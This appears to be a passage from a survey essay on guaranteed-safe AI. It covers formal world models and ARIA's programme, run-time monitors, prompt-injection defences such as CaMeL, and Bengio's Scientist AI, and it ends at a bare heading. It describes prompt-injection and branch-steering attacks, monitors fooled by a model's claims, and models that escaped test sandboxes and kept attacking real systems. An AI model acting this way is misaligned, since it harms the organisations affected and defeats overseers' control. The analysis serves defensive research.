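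A capable planner makes the problem worse. Suppose an AI considers a thousand plans, and the model omits a danger in ten of them. A random choice would land on one of the ten only 1 per cent of the time. But if omitting the danger makes those ten score better than the rest, a good optimiser will choose one of them almost every time, even if it has no intent to cause harm. The model's average accuracy on ordinary data is therefore poor evidence about δ, which has to hold for the plan the AI picks. Specifications have the same problem. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that tracks harm well in normal conditions may stop doing so once an AI optimises against it.

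### The open agency architecture

In December 2022, David "davidad" Dalrymple had already sketched a whole system of this kind in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. It separates learning about the world and people's wishes from planning, and both from acting in real time. Some AI services would help people write a formal world model, and others would help them express what they want in the model's terms. A planner would then search for policies, a verified simulator would look for the worst outcome each policy could lead to, and representatives of the people affected would decide whether to deploy one.

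Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* emphasises that even when a design splits up the roles, arbitrarily capable models could perform any or all of them. The AI that helps to write the world model might therefore be as capable, and as hard to trust, as the planner.

Dalrymple's aim was to get safely through the period in which powerful AI could cause a catastrophe, leaving more ambitious forms of alignment for later. The plan depends on four conditions:

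- **Scientific sufficiency.** People can train a world model that is accurate enough for this purpose and that humans understand as well as they understand existing science.
- **Deontic sufficiency.** There are features of the future, simple enough for people to understand, such that keeping them all near zero makes an existential catastrophe unlikely. Keeping them there must also be feasible.
- **Model-checking feasibility.** A checker can establish good bounds on a policy's behaviour soon enough to matter. AI may speed the checker up but must not be able to affect its correctness.
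- **Time-bounded optimisation.** Developers can limit how far ahead the AI plans, so that it has no reason to lock in a particular future.

davidad argued that if any condition failed, people would find out before deployment, so the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is convincing for model checking, because if nobody can find a proof, nothing gets deployed. It is much less convincing for the first two conditions. If the model leaves out some way of causing harm, the proof goes through and the project appears to have succeeded. Reviewers might spot the gap, but the method doesn't guarantee that they will.

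His main protection against gaps is a conservative model, which covers a range of possibilities instead of a single forecast. Suppose the managers of a power grid expect demand of 100 units tomorrow, and the model allows anything from 80 to 120. A plan to supply 110 units fails and a plan to supply 125 passes. If they widen the range to 50–200 but the power stations can produce only 150, no plan passes. One commenter on the essay said the key hope was a set of models wide enough for at least one of them to expose any hostile plan, but narrow enough for useful plans to pass. The commenter thought a much smaller example should then be possible, and reported that davidad seemed to agree.

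If the real world lies within the range, the conservative model removes δ from the bound. If there is a chance γ that it lies outside, the risk is at most ε + γ. Widening the range makes γ smaller but means rejecting more good plans, and people still have to judge the value of γ.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

In 2024, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, began to put these ideas into practice through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme. In the programme's original thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that works out the consequences of another AI's actions and keeps that AI within agreed limits. Developers would adapt frontier models to write the world model and specifications, search for proofs, and train a controller that is easy to verify. Teams of people would audit the world models,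 which would serve as the "root of trust".

Dalrymple looked for applications that were complicated but well understood, such as balancing electricity grids and managing supply chains. He also had a political aim, which was for rival developers to agree to use gatekeepers. They might find this rational if gatekeepers could deliver more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unconstrained AI and, within 15 years, make it safe to use superhuman AI fully.

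The programme changed course in November 2025. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple abandoned the search for a team to develop the specialised AI shortly before applications closed. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought they would gain most of the necessary abilities without ARIA's help. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for this work into tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. ARIA explained that rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

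Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, then took over as director. In a new thesis, again titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann (May 2026) writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. Ammann also acknowledges that proof has limits, since "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions" as proof search scales up. The programme therefore funds tools that help people write and audit specifications, for example by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions.

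Ammann lists as an open question whether to assume that frontier models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030". The assumption matters even in a programme built on not trusting these models, because the programme still needs their help where it most needs human judgement, as in drafting specifications. A sound checker would reject a hostile model's proof of a false theorem, but it would not detect the omission if the model left an inconvenient case out of the specification.

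ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work on the grounds that other companies' models would soon make it unnecessary, so the change of course is not evidence that guarantees are impossible. But it postponed the hardest test. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall, a program that controls traffic between computers. A world model is easiest to get right for software, and DARPA's tests on aircraft had already shown that verified software can withstand attack. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to power grids and medical devices, but the programme has not yet demonstrated the original idea, an AI running a physical system under a proven limit on harm.

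### Putting intentions into formal language

Some requirements are easy to formalise, such as a rule that two motors never run in opposite directions at the same time. "Do no harm" is much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition that gives every outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and sets a default utility for what would normally be expected. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome with utility below the default and some alternative would have led to a better one.

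Suppose an AI dispatcher delays an ambulance and the patient ends up at 0.4, when prompt dispatch would have led to 0.8. If the default is 0.7, the delay caused harm. In a town where ambulances are usually late, someone might set the default at 0.3, and the same delay would count as harmless. The definition is precise, but whoever chooses the default decides much of the moral question. Dalrymple and colleagues present the definition as only a starting point.

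Another option is to learn the specification from people's behaviour. But many different goals can explain the same behaviour, even with unlimited data. Someone who always takes the stairs may want exercise or may be afraid of lifts, and we couldn't find out which by watching them climb more stairs. Learned specifications are also hard for people to read, and therefore hard to audit.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour runs into theoretical limits as well as practical ones. Young proves, for example, that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. This matters less than it may seem for systems designed to be verified, because engineers routinely solve large instances of NP-complete problems and can avoid designs that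 lead to the hard cases.

Most defenders of guaranteed safe AI reply that they don't need to formalise everything people value. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, early 2025) explains that a specification would usually list conditions a particular system must avoid, such as an overheated power line. A specification for the whole system can also be simpler than one for its parts. For example, engineers can require a self-driving car to keep a safe distance from people without formally defining how its neural network should recognise a person.

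davidad compares formal specifications to laws, which have reduced the amount of bad behaviour without capturing all of morality. The comparison is a fair one for limited rules. But courts can interpret a badly worded law, and people who look for loopholes are about as clever as the people who write the laws. A verifier applies the specification exactly as written, possibly to an AI that is much better at finding loopholes than its authors.

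Even a short list of rules may become long when written in a formal language, as the thousands of lines of specification for Philipp's solver checkers suggest. Ammann's interest in better auditing tools therefore seems justified, though the AI systems that help with the audit will also need oversight.

### Biology, society and the physical world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and never to the world. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the Perseverance lander's own software would not cause it to fail on Mars, but they did not prove that it would land. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so flawless software would lower the failure rate only from about 50 to about 40 per cent.

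Biology seems harder still. Dickson argues that to predict precisely whether a new virus is harmful, scientists would have to simulate it in a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data, and a map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

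Ammann replies that a guarantee needs a model whose claims are true, but not necessarily exact. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, scientists could pair each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and check whether the pair could let the virus in. With ten viral proteins and, say, 5,000 human ones, this would take 50,000 small calculations instead of one impossible simulation. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable for a conservative test.

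This answers the claim that the whole body would have to be simulated. However, some viruses use several proteins together to enter a cell, which a comparison of pairs might miss. A DNA sequence can also do harm without infecting anyone, for example by encoding a poison or destroying a crop. Showing that a sequence cannot enter a human cell in any of the ways we modelled is useful, but it is much weaker than showing that the sequence is harmless.

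Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, makes a more modest proposal in the comments on Ammann's reply. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted DNA sequences, and the proof would show only that a synthesis machine refuses everything else. Engineers could plausibly build such a machine. The proof wouldn't require formalising human biology, but people would still have to trust the board's list.

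A related objection applies even to pure software. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, one participant accepted that a programmer could prove almost anything about a program's own behaviour, but objected that the program might send a series of ordinary requests to a remote database and trigger a bug that nobody knows about. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every way every other system might break. Omohundro answered that he wants to prove that our infrastructure can withstand attack, which is a more achievable goal than proving that an AI will never harm anything.

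Participants in the same discussion also considered whether physics could supply the missing model. Omohundro pointed out that the known laws cover everything in ordinary human experience. Others doubted that anyone could derive something like the behaviour of freezing water from those laws without relying on experiments along the way. If they are right, even complete laws of physics wouldn't give a verifier a usable model, because engineers would still have to choose approximations, and each approximation adds to δ.

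Dalrymple and colleagues give a more general reason for optimism. An AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need to predict the world well, so good enough world models must be possible. But the AI's own model might be as unreadable as the rest of the AI, and people need one they can audit. They also note that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, so modelling an environment may be easier than understanding an AI that acts in it. This argument works well for chess and perhaps for a power grid, but it is weaker for an economy because nobody has a set of rules that describes one.

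Human psychology is one of the hardest things to model, and a very capable AI might hide a manipulative message in an otherwise correct answer. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys one bit of information. If 1,024 plans were acceptable, its choice among them could convey ten bits. A commenter pointed out that the AI might also signal through its response time. Few valuable tasks have a single correct answer, and another commenter asked what share of economically valuable work the method would still allow. Ammann does not claim that the approach suits chatbots, or AI systems that can discover and exploit new physical principles.

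One critic, who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, complained that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when asked whether guarantees are feasible, and to dangerous general AI when asked why guarantees matter. The complaint has some merit. Ammann's best answer is that many narrow successes would together reduce the danger, because secure power grids and software would leave a hostile AI with fewer targets. That is a good reason to fund the work, but it would still leave an AI unconstrained if its developers never put it behind a gatekeeper.

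Ammann and Dalrymple et al. both stress that every safety plan makes assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. Writing assumptions down makes them easier to challenge, but not more likely to be true.

### Run-time monitors and backup controllers

Since any model may be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues also propose monitoring the system while it runs. A run-time monitor compares incoming data with the model's predictions and switches control to a simpler, more cautious backup if they disagree. Switching the AI off instead is not always safe, for example when it is driving a car.

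Ammann describes a version called the black-box simplex architecture, which doesn't require proof that the advanced controller is safe. Before each step, the monitor checks only that the backup controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards. Suppose a driverless shuttle is travelling at 20 metres per second, 65 metres from an obstacle, and its backup controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The shuttle needs 40 metres to stop.

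1. The advanced controller proposes to hold its speed for one second. That would leave 45 metres, which is enough, so the monitor allows it.
2. The controller proposes to hold its speed for another second. That would leave only 25 metres, so the monitor refuses and the backup brakes at once.
3. The shuttle stops 5 metres from the obstacle.

The monitor did not depend on how the advanced controller worked, so the controller could be a neural network of any size, even a hostile one. Zhou and colleagues used a similar arrangement to screen the steps that language models proposed for a battery.

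The monitor did need an accurate figure for how well the brakes work. On ice, the shuttle might slow at only 2 metres per second squared and need 100 metres to stop. It would hit the obstacle at about 15 metres per second, even though every check had passed. A second monitor might detect that the shuttle was slowing less than predicted, but too late to prevent the collision. The designer can assume the road is icy all year round, which makes the shuttle safer and slower, or add an ice sensor and trust it.

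The critic from the workshop called run-time monitoring an excellent idea, but said it would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. This is unfair as a criticism of the method, because the proof covers only the case where the world model is right, and the monitor checks for signs that it is wrong. But it is a reasonable complaint about the word "guaranteed", which many readers will take to mean more than a proof that depends on assumptions.

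A backup controller also needs a safe state to return to and enough time to reach it. Shuttles and power grids often have both. But if an AI agent emails a customer's records to a stranger, the backup controller can't undo the disclosure.

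## Keeping untrusted information away from decisions

An agent that handles private data needs protection that works before it acts. One of the main dangers is prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions into text that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent obeys them. The coding assistant that ran a stranger's program did so because of a prompt injection in a project description. Engineers haven't found a way to make language models immune, but since 2023 they have partly worked around the problem by designing agents in which a hijacked model can do much less harm.

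### Why training gives no guarantee

Older software had a similar problem, called SQL injection. If a website builds database commands by pasting in whatever visitors type, a visitor can type something that the database runs as a command. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why this fix doesn't work for language models. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of text, and predicts what comes next. Nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between instructions and data. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and advises developers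 to use ordinary software outside the model to limit what it can do when an injection succeeds.

Developers train models to give priority to instructions from developers and users, and this helps. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05 per cent of the attacks that OpenAI's automated attacker sent directly through chat. When the instructions were in content that an agent was processing, the attacks succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which attacks succeeded against all 13 models, in 0.5 to 8.5 per cent of attempts.

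A success rate of half a per cent is still a risk because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 92 per cent. More training of the same kind may not help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

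Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that no training method can guarantee that a model separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. Their theorem covers any system that tells the two apart by content alone. An attacker who controls the content can imitate whatever features the system relies on, so some text will pass for a trusted instruction with nonzero probability. The proof is only a sketch, and it nearly assumes its conclusion, that every learned boundary can be crossed. The probability of a successful imitation might also be tiny. But the argument does show that a guarantee would need a label of origin that a trusted component attaches from outside the model and that no text can forge.

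### Two models instead of one

Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, proposed a design that doesn't require any model to resist it. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, divides an assistant into three components:

- The **privileged model** takes requests from the user and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text.
- The **quarantined model** reads untrusted text but has no tools. The designer assumes that it may "go rogue at any moment".
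- The **controller** is ordinary software that runs the tools and carries data between the other two.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model sends the controller commands to fetch the email and store it as VAR1, have the quarantined model summarize VAR1, store the summary as VAR2, and display VAR2. The privileged model handles only the names, so an instruction in the email never reaches it. The controller may also pass the privileged model an answer from a short fixed list, such as "invoice" or "complaint", because an answer like that can't contain a new instruction.

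Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats the whole design. The summary could also trick the user directly. But he considered the usual alternative, asking the user to approve every action, even worse, because users soon learn to click "OK" without reading.

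The design also had a flaw that Willison learned of only two years later. Hostile text can change the data that the assistant's actions use, even though it can't choose the actions.

### CaMeL, step by step

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, addresses this flaw. Its system, CaMeL, keeps the two models but adds an interpreter that records where every piece of data came from. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) goes through one of the paper's examples. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name.

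1. The planner, which is the privileged model, sees only this request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language, with steps to find the notes, extract the address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it.
2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts to run the program. It fetches the notes and labels them with their source and with the people allowed to read them. If other people can edit the notes, it treats them as untrusted.
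3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns an address and a name. It has no tools, and its answer has to fit a set format, such as that of an email address.
4. The interpreter labels both answers as derived from the notes, so they are untrusted too.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a policy to the labels. For example, the policy might allow the email only if the address belongs to a contact the user already trusts. Otherwise the interpreter refuses, or asks the user.

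Suppose someone has tampered with the notes, and the quarantined model returns a stranger's address. The planner has already written the program, so the tampering can't add a step, such as forwarding the user's whole mailbox. The address reaches the last step with an untrusted label, and the policy stops the email even though neither model has detected an attack.

The protection depends on what the policy checks. If the tampering changes the document's name to that of a confidential salary list, a policy that checks only the address will let the list go to Bob. A policy that also checks who may read each document would stop this. But if the tampering substitutes an old draft that Bob is allowed to read, both checks pass and Bob gets the wrong document.

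Debenedetti and colleagues say they have not fully solved prompt injection, since somebody has to write and maintain the policies. If the policies are too strict, the user constantly gets requests for approval and may start clicking "OK" without checking again. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he struggles to think through such policies.

### What the separation achieves and costs

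AgentDojo is a set of 97 ordinary tasks, such as sending messages and paying bills, with 35 goals that an attacker might try to achieve by planting text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, adapted it for teams of agents, where one agent delegates work to two or more specialists. They ran each of five models on 949 attacked tasks with no defence, then with a separate CaMeL in each agent, then with an extended CaMeL that also protects the messages between agents. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

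| Model | No defence | CaMeL in each agent | Extended CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Peters-Gill and colleagues turned off all the policies for these tests, so the improvement comes entirely from keeping untrusted text away from the planners. The improvement is impressive for the two models that were easy to hijack, but the tests provide little evidence about GPT-5.5, which resisted every attack without any help. It may still be vulnerable to attacks adapted to it, like those competitors used against all 13 models in the public competition. For the newest models, the case for CaMeL rests mainly on the argument about its design, because they resist a fixed set of attacks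 too easily for the tests to show a difference.

In the same study, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate on 112 tasks in managing industrial equipment by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most of the failures happened because the planner has to commit to a program before it sees any data. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds it empty can look somewhere else, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already covers that case. Stronger models write better plans, so the drop in success rate will probably keep shrinking.

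Policies can also block legitimate tasks. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with its policies on the 97 AgentDojo tasks, with no attacks and a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the planner. It completed 49 tasks, and the policies blocked at least 17 of the others. Another 22 failed because the plan didn't do what the user wanted, which a better planner might fix.

A designer can avoid some of this downside by building a narrower agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), think that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They ask instead which restricted agents could do useful work safely. David C recommends a simple restriction based on least privilege. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges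 should drop to that person's. An agent that reads an email from a stranger could then do only what the stranger was allowed to do.

### Screens, teams of agents and rules about order

An agent that operates a computer through its screen is harder to protect because it normally looks at the screen before every click, and the screen may show hostile text. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes the whole program in advance, with branches for the different things that might appear. A quarantined model then looks at the screen and answers questions such as where a button is. The programs averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo tasks, and about half of their steps were fallbacks that a given run didn't use.

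Foerster and colleagues say that this defence keeps up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence, the system completed 62 (57 per cent) with it within five attempts, but only 31 (28 per cent) on the first. The higher figure applies only if somebody can tell which attempt worked. The defence used only 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes), while a variant that went back to the planner at every step used 29.6 times as many.

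Hostile content can still influence which branch the program takes. It can't add a step, but it can mislead the quarantined model about what is on the screen, so that the agent clicks on an advertisement, for example. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Policies do little to stop it because the same click might log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer. The researchers tried two ways of cross-checking the quarantined model's answers, and their own attacks got past both.

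Teams of agents have a different weakness. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, every attack that succeeded when CaMeL protected the agents individually worked the same way. One agent received hostile text as data and included it in its instructions to a second agent, whose planner treated it as a trusted request. Both agents followed their own rules, but the combination was unsafe. In the extended version, agents send instructions and data to each other through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on something a tool returned. This is essentially the same fix used against SQL injection. It lowered the success rate on the industrial tasks by another 3.2 percentage points, and so far it covers only teams in which each agent takes instructions from a single superior.

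This approach depends on accurate labels, and CaMeL's interpreter can get them wrong. Suppose a program sets a variable to "urgent" if an email mentions a deadline and to "routine" if it doesn't. The variable contains no text from the email, but its value depends on the email, and the interpreter may still label it as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their version has the same gap. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that some features of Python make it difficult to give strong guarantees about information flow, and suggests replacing Python with a simpler language designed for security. That seems sensible, since the interpreter is part of the trusted base and a simpler one would be easier to prove correct.

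CaMeL also checks each action separately, so it has no natural way to express rules about the order of events. For example, a security team's agent might need approval before it disconnects a computer from the network, and might have to close every incident report it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT translates the planner's program into a map of all the steps it could take. A program called a model checker then searches the map exhaustively for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the planner gets a description of the path and tries again before any tool runs.

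CaMeLoT could reproduce 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo. The other six depend on facts that are known only while the program runs. CaMeLoT also caught all seven unsafe plans in a security-team scenario, whereas a simplified CaMeL caught one. But the researchers had deliberately chosen rules that CaMeL wasn't built to express. CaMeLoT treats data of uncertain origin as untrusted and ignores the conditions that control loops and branches, so it will reject some safe plans.

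One test involved no hostile text. A user in a hurry told the agent to skip the approval and disconnect the computer at once. The planner wrote a program to do so, and CaMeLoT rejected it, because a rule about the plan itself applies regardless of what made the plan bad.

### The planner stays in the trusted base

CaMeL is designed to defend against an attacker who plants text for the agent to read. It assumes that the planner will try to do what the user asked. If the planner is misaligned, keeping hostile text away from it doesn't help, because the harmful plan comes from the planner itself.

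In the example with Bob, a misaligned planner could write a program that also sends the document to an address the planner chose. CaMeLoT labels anything written directly into the program as trusted, which is reasonable if hostile text is the only threat. A rule requiring the recipient's address to come from a trusted source would therefore let the email through. A policy that lists who may read the document could still stop it. So the planner doesn't have to be trusted for properties that the policies can enforce without relying on it, but it does for everything else, including whether the plan serves the user.

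Bhattarai and Vu try to reduce this reliance by treating the whole language model as untrusted. In their proposed design, the model can only suggest actions from a fixed list, and a small program decides whether to allow each one. They say this prevents forbidden actions but not harm through permitted ones. The more an agent is allowed to do, the more ways a misaligned planner has to cause harm without breaking a rule.

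### When the barrier isn't there

All these designs also assume that the running system has the separation they specify. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target and was told it had no internet access, although a misconfiguration had left it connected.

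Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the first disclosure, attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. Neither company knew about the connection. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 test records, but the search missed the set that contained the fourth. A later search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

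Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The isolation was a trusted component, and nobody had checked it well enough. But correct configuration isn't always sufficient. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the AI Security Institute, where the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

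Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but later found that the models had also been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way. Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the systems were real, it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped once it realised that its target was real, but continued the attack in most reruns.

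Anthropic then tested whether its monitoring systems would have caught the models. One kind of monitor, which examines a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated. Text from an untrusted source had reached the component that makes the decision, which is the kind of mistake CaMeL is designed to prevent. A monitor can check the network to find out whether a machine is connected to the internet, without relying on what the model says.

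## When a trained model can itself be trusted

A short program can check whether a machine is connected to the internet, but not whether an email would hurt someone or whether a plan serves the user. A designer who needs that kind of judgement usually has to put a trained model in the trusted base. CaMeL relies on its planner in this way, and debate often relies on an AI judge. The four main reasons to think such a model is trustworthy are that it behaved well in tests, it is too weak to do much harm, its training gave it no reason to cause harm, or researchers have examined its internal workings and found nothing wrong.

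### Behaviour in tests

Developers rely heavily on tests, but a test only shows how a model behaves when it may suspect it is being tested. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is misaligned, and that a misaligned model would behave well whenever it suspected a test and badly otherwise. If it would suspect 96 per cent of tests, one good result lowers the tester's estimate only to 9.6 per cent. A hundred good results would be much more reassuring if the model suspected each test independently of the others, because a misaligned model would then have only about a 2 per cent chance of passing them all. But the tests it doesn't suspect may be the ones where it has nothing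 to gain by misbehaving, and it would pass those too.

The 96 per cent figure makes Mythos 5.2's good results less informative, but it is not evidence that the model is misaligned, because a well-behaved model can also notice that it is in a test.

### Limited ability

Anthropic publishes estimates of how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from the company's summer 2025 models to be "very low, but not fully negligible". The company's estimate for July 2026 was "low".

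METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the newer estimate in October 2026 and agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined an argument from February 2026 and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from models automating research was very low.

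A model's weakness is a good reason not to fear it, but only until the model improves enough to be dangerous, and somebody has to notice when that happens. Tests of ability can also mislead, as when the language model built from "Alice" and "Bob" scored zero on questions it plainly had the knowledge to answer.

Weakness is also a drawback in a monitor. In a May 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that developers must choose between a small monitor, which may miss the tricks of a cleverer agent, and one as capable as the agent, which has usually gone through the same kind of training and may have the same faults. He proposes to address this by changing the training.

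### A predictor that learns from claims without believing them

Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. LawZero's proposal, Scientist AI, responds to two problems in ordinary training. Pre-training teaches a model to imitate people, who want to survive and to protect others like them. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers for their effect on whoever grades them. Either stage could give a model goals that nobody chose. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call this "implicit agency" in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

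Their design centres on a Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Before training it, developers would sort their data into facts and claims. Measurements, proved theorems and program outputs would be recorded as facts, and nearly everything else as claims, with their sources and dates. For example, if a 2025 web page by the Flat Earth Society says that the Earth accelerates upwards, the data would record as fact that the society said so in 2025. The Predictor would still have to estimate the probability that the Earth does accelerate upwards.

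The Predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that someone should hold after starting with some prior beliefs and taking all the evidence into account. If P₀ is the prior and Dₙ the dataset, the posterior probability of statement y in context x is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

and the Predictor's output, Q(y | x), is an estimate of it.

For example, suppose the prior probability that a drug lowers blood pressure is 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. The manufacturer announces that it does. If manufacturers say this nine times in ten when it's true and six times in ten when it's false, the announcement multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the probability rises to 27 per cent. If a trial then produces a result that is eight times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't, the odds rise to 3 to 1, or a probability of 75 per cent. A thousand websites copying the announcement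 would add almost no evidence, because the announcement already explains the copies, but a model trained to imitate text would learn to repeat the claim.

In most subjects the data contain many claims and few established facts, so the Predictor might never learn to estimate whether anything is true. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a second trained part, the Explainer, which suggests statements that could account for a record. Whenever the record says that someone claimed X, the Explainer must suggest "X is true", and the Predictor must give that statement a probability. The Explainer also helps with hard questions after training. For example, it might propose the steps of a proof, which users could read, and the Predictor would judge each step before judging the conclusion.

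Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor honest because its answers depend on the prior, the evidence and the available computing power, but not on the effects of those answers. An honest Predictor can still be wrong. They specify what separating claims from facts must achieve, but give no finished method for doing it. If the sorter labels a false claim as a fact, training will make the Predictor assign high probability to it, so the sorter is part of the trusted base.

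### Never rewarding the effects of an answer

An accurate forecaster can still be dangerous if it can make its forecasts come true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the result. One way to be right is to predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game.

To avoid creating this incentive, Bengio and colleagues require that the training signal depend only on the prior and a fixed dataset. Nobody may reward a version of the Predictor, or choose it over another version, because of what its answers caused. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. If someone asks how a share price would move after the Predictor published a certain forecast, training rewards the Predictor for matching the posterior, whether the price would go up or down. Observations made after release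 can go into the dataset for a later model, but only as ordinary evidence. This is a strict rule for a business, because a company that drops one version and develops another based on customers' reactions is selecting for consequences.

They also state the idea mathematically. If the prior and everything known about the past treat two futures as equally likely, training must treat a predictor the same way as a copy of it with the labels of those futures swapped. In their example, a number z moves one step left or right at a time, and publishing a forecast changes the odds of each step. A predictor with a hidden goal of bringing the number to 5 would push right from both 3 and −3. But left and right are mirror images here, so a predictor that satisfies the symmetry has to push in opposite directions from 3 and −3, and therefore cannot drive the number to 5 from every starting point.

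However, it can drive the number to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image, as Bengio and colleagues point out. They leave open how many real outcomes have the kind of mirror image the argument needs. For example, "the operators switched off their monitoring" has no obvious, equally likely mirror image. They also acknowledge that outsiders could hardly verify the property from a predictor's answers. The plain rule against rewarding consequences seems more useful in practice, because an auditor can look for violations in the training code.

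### The guardrail

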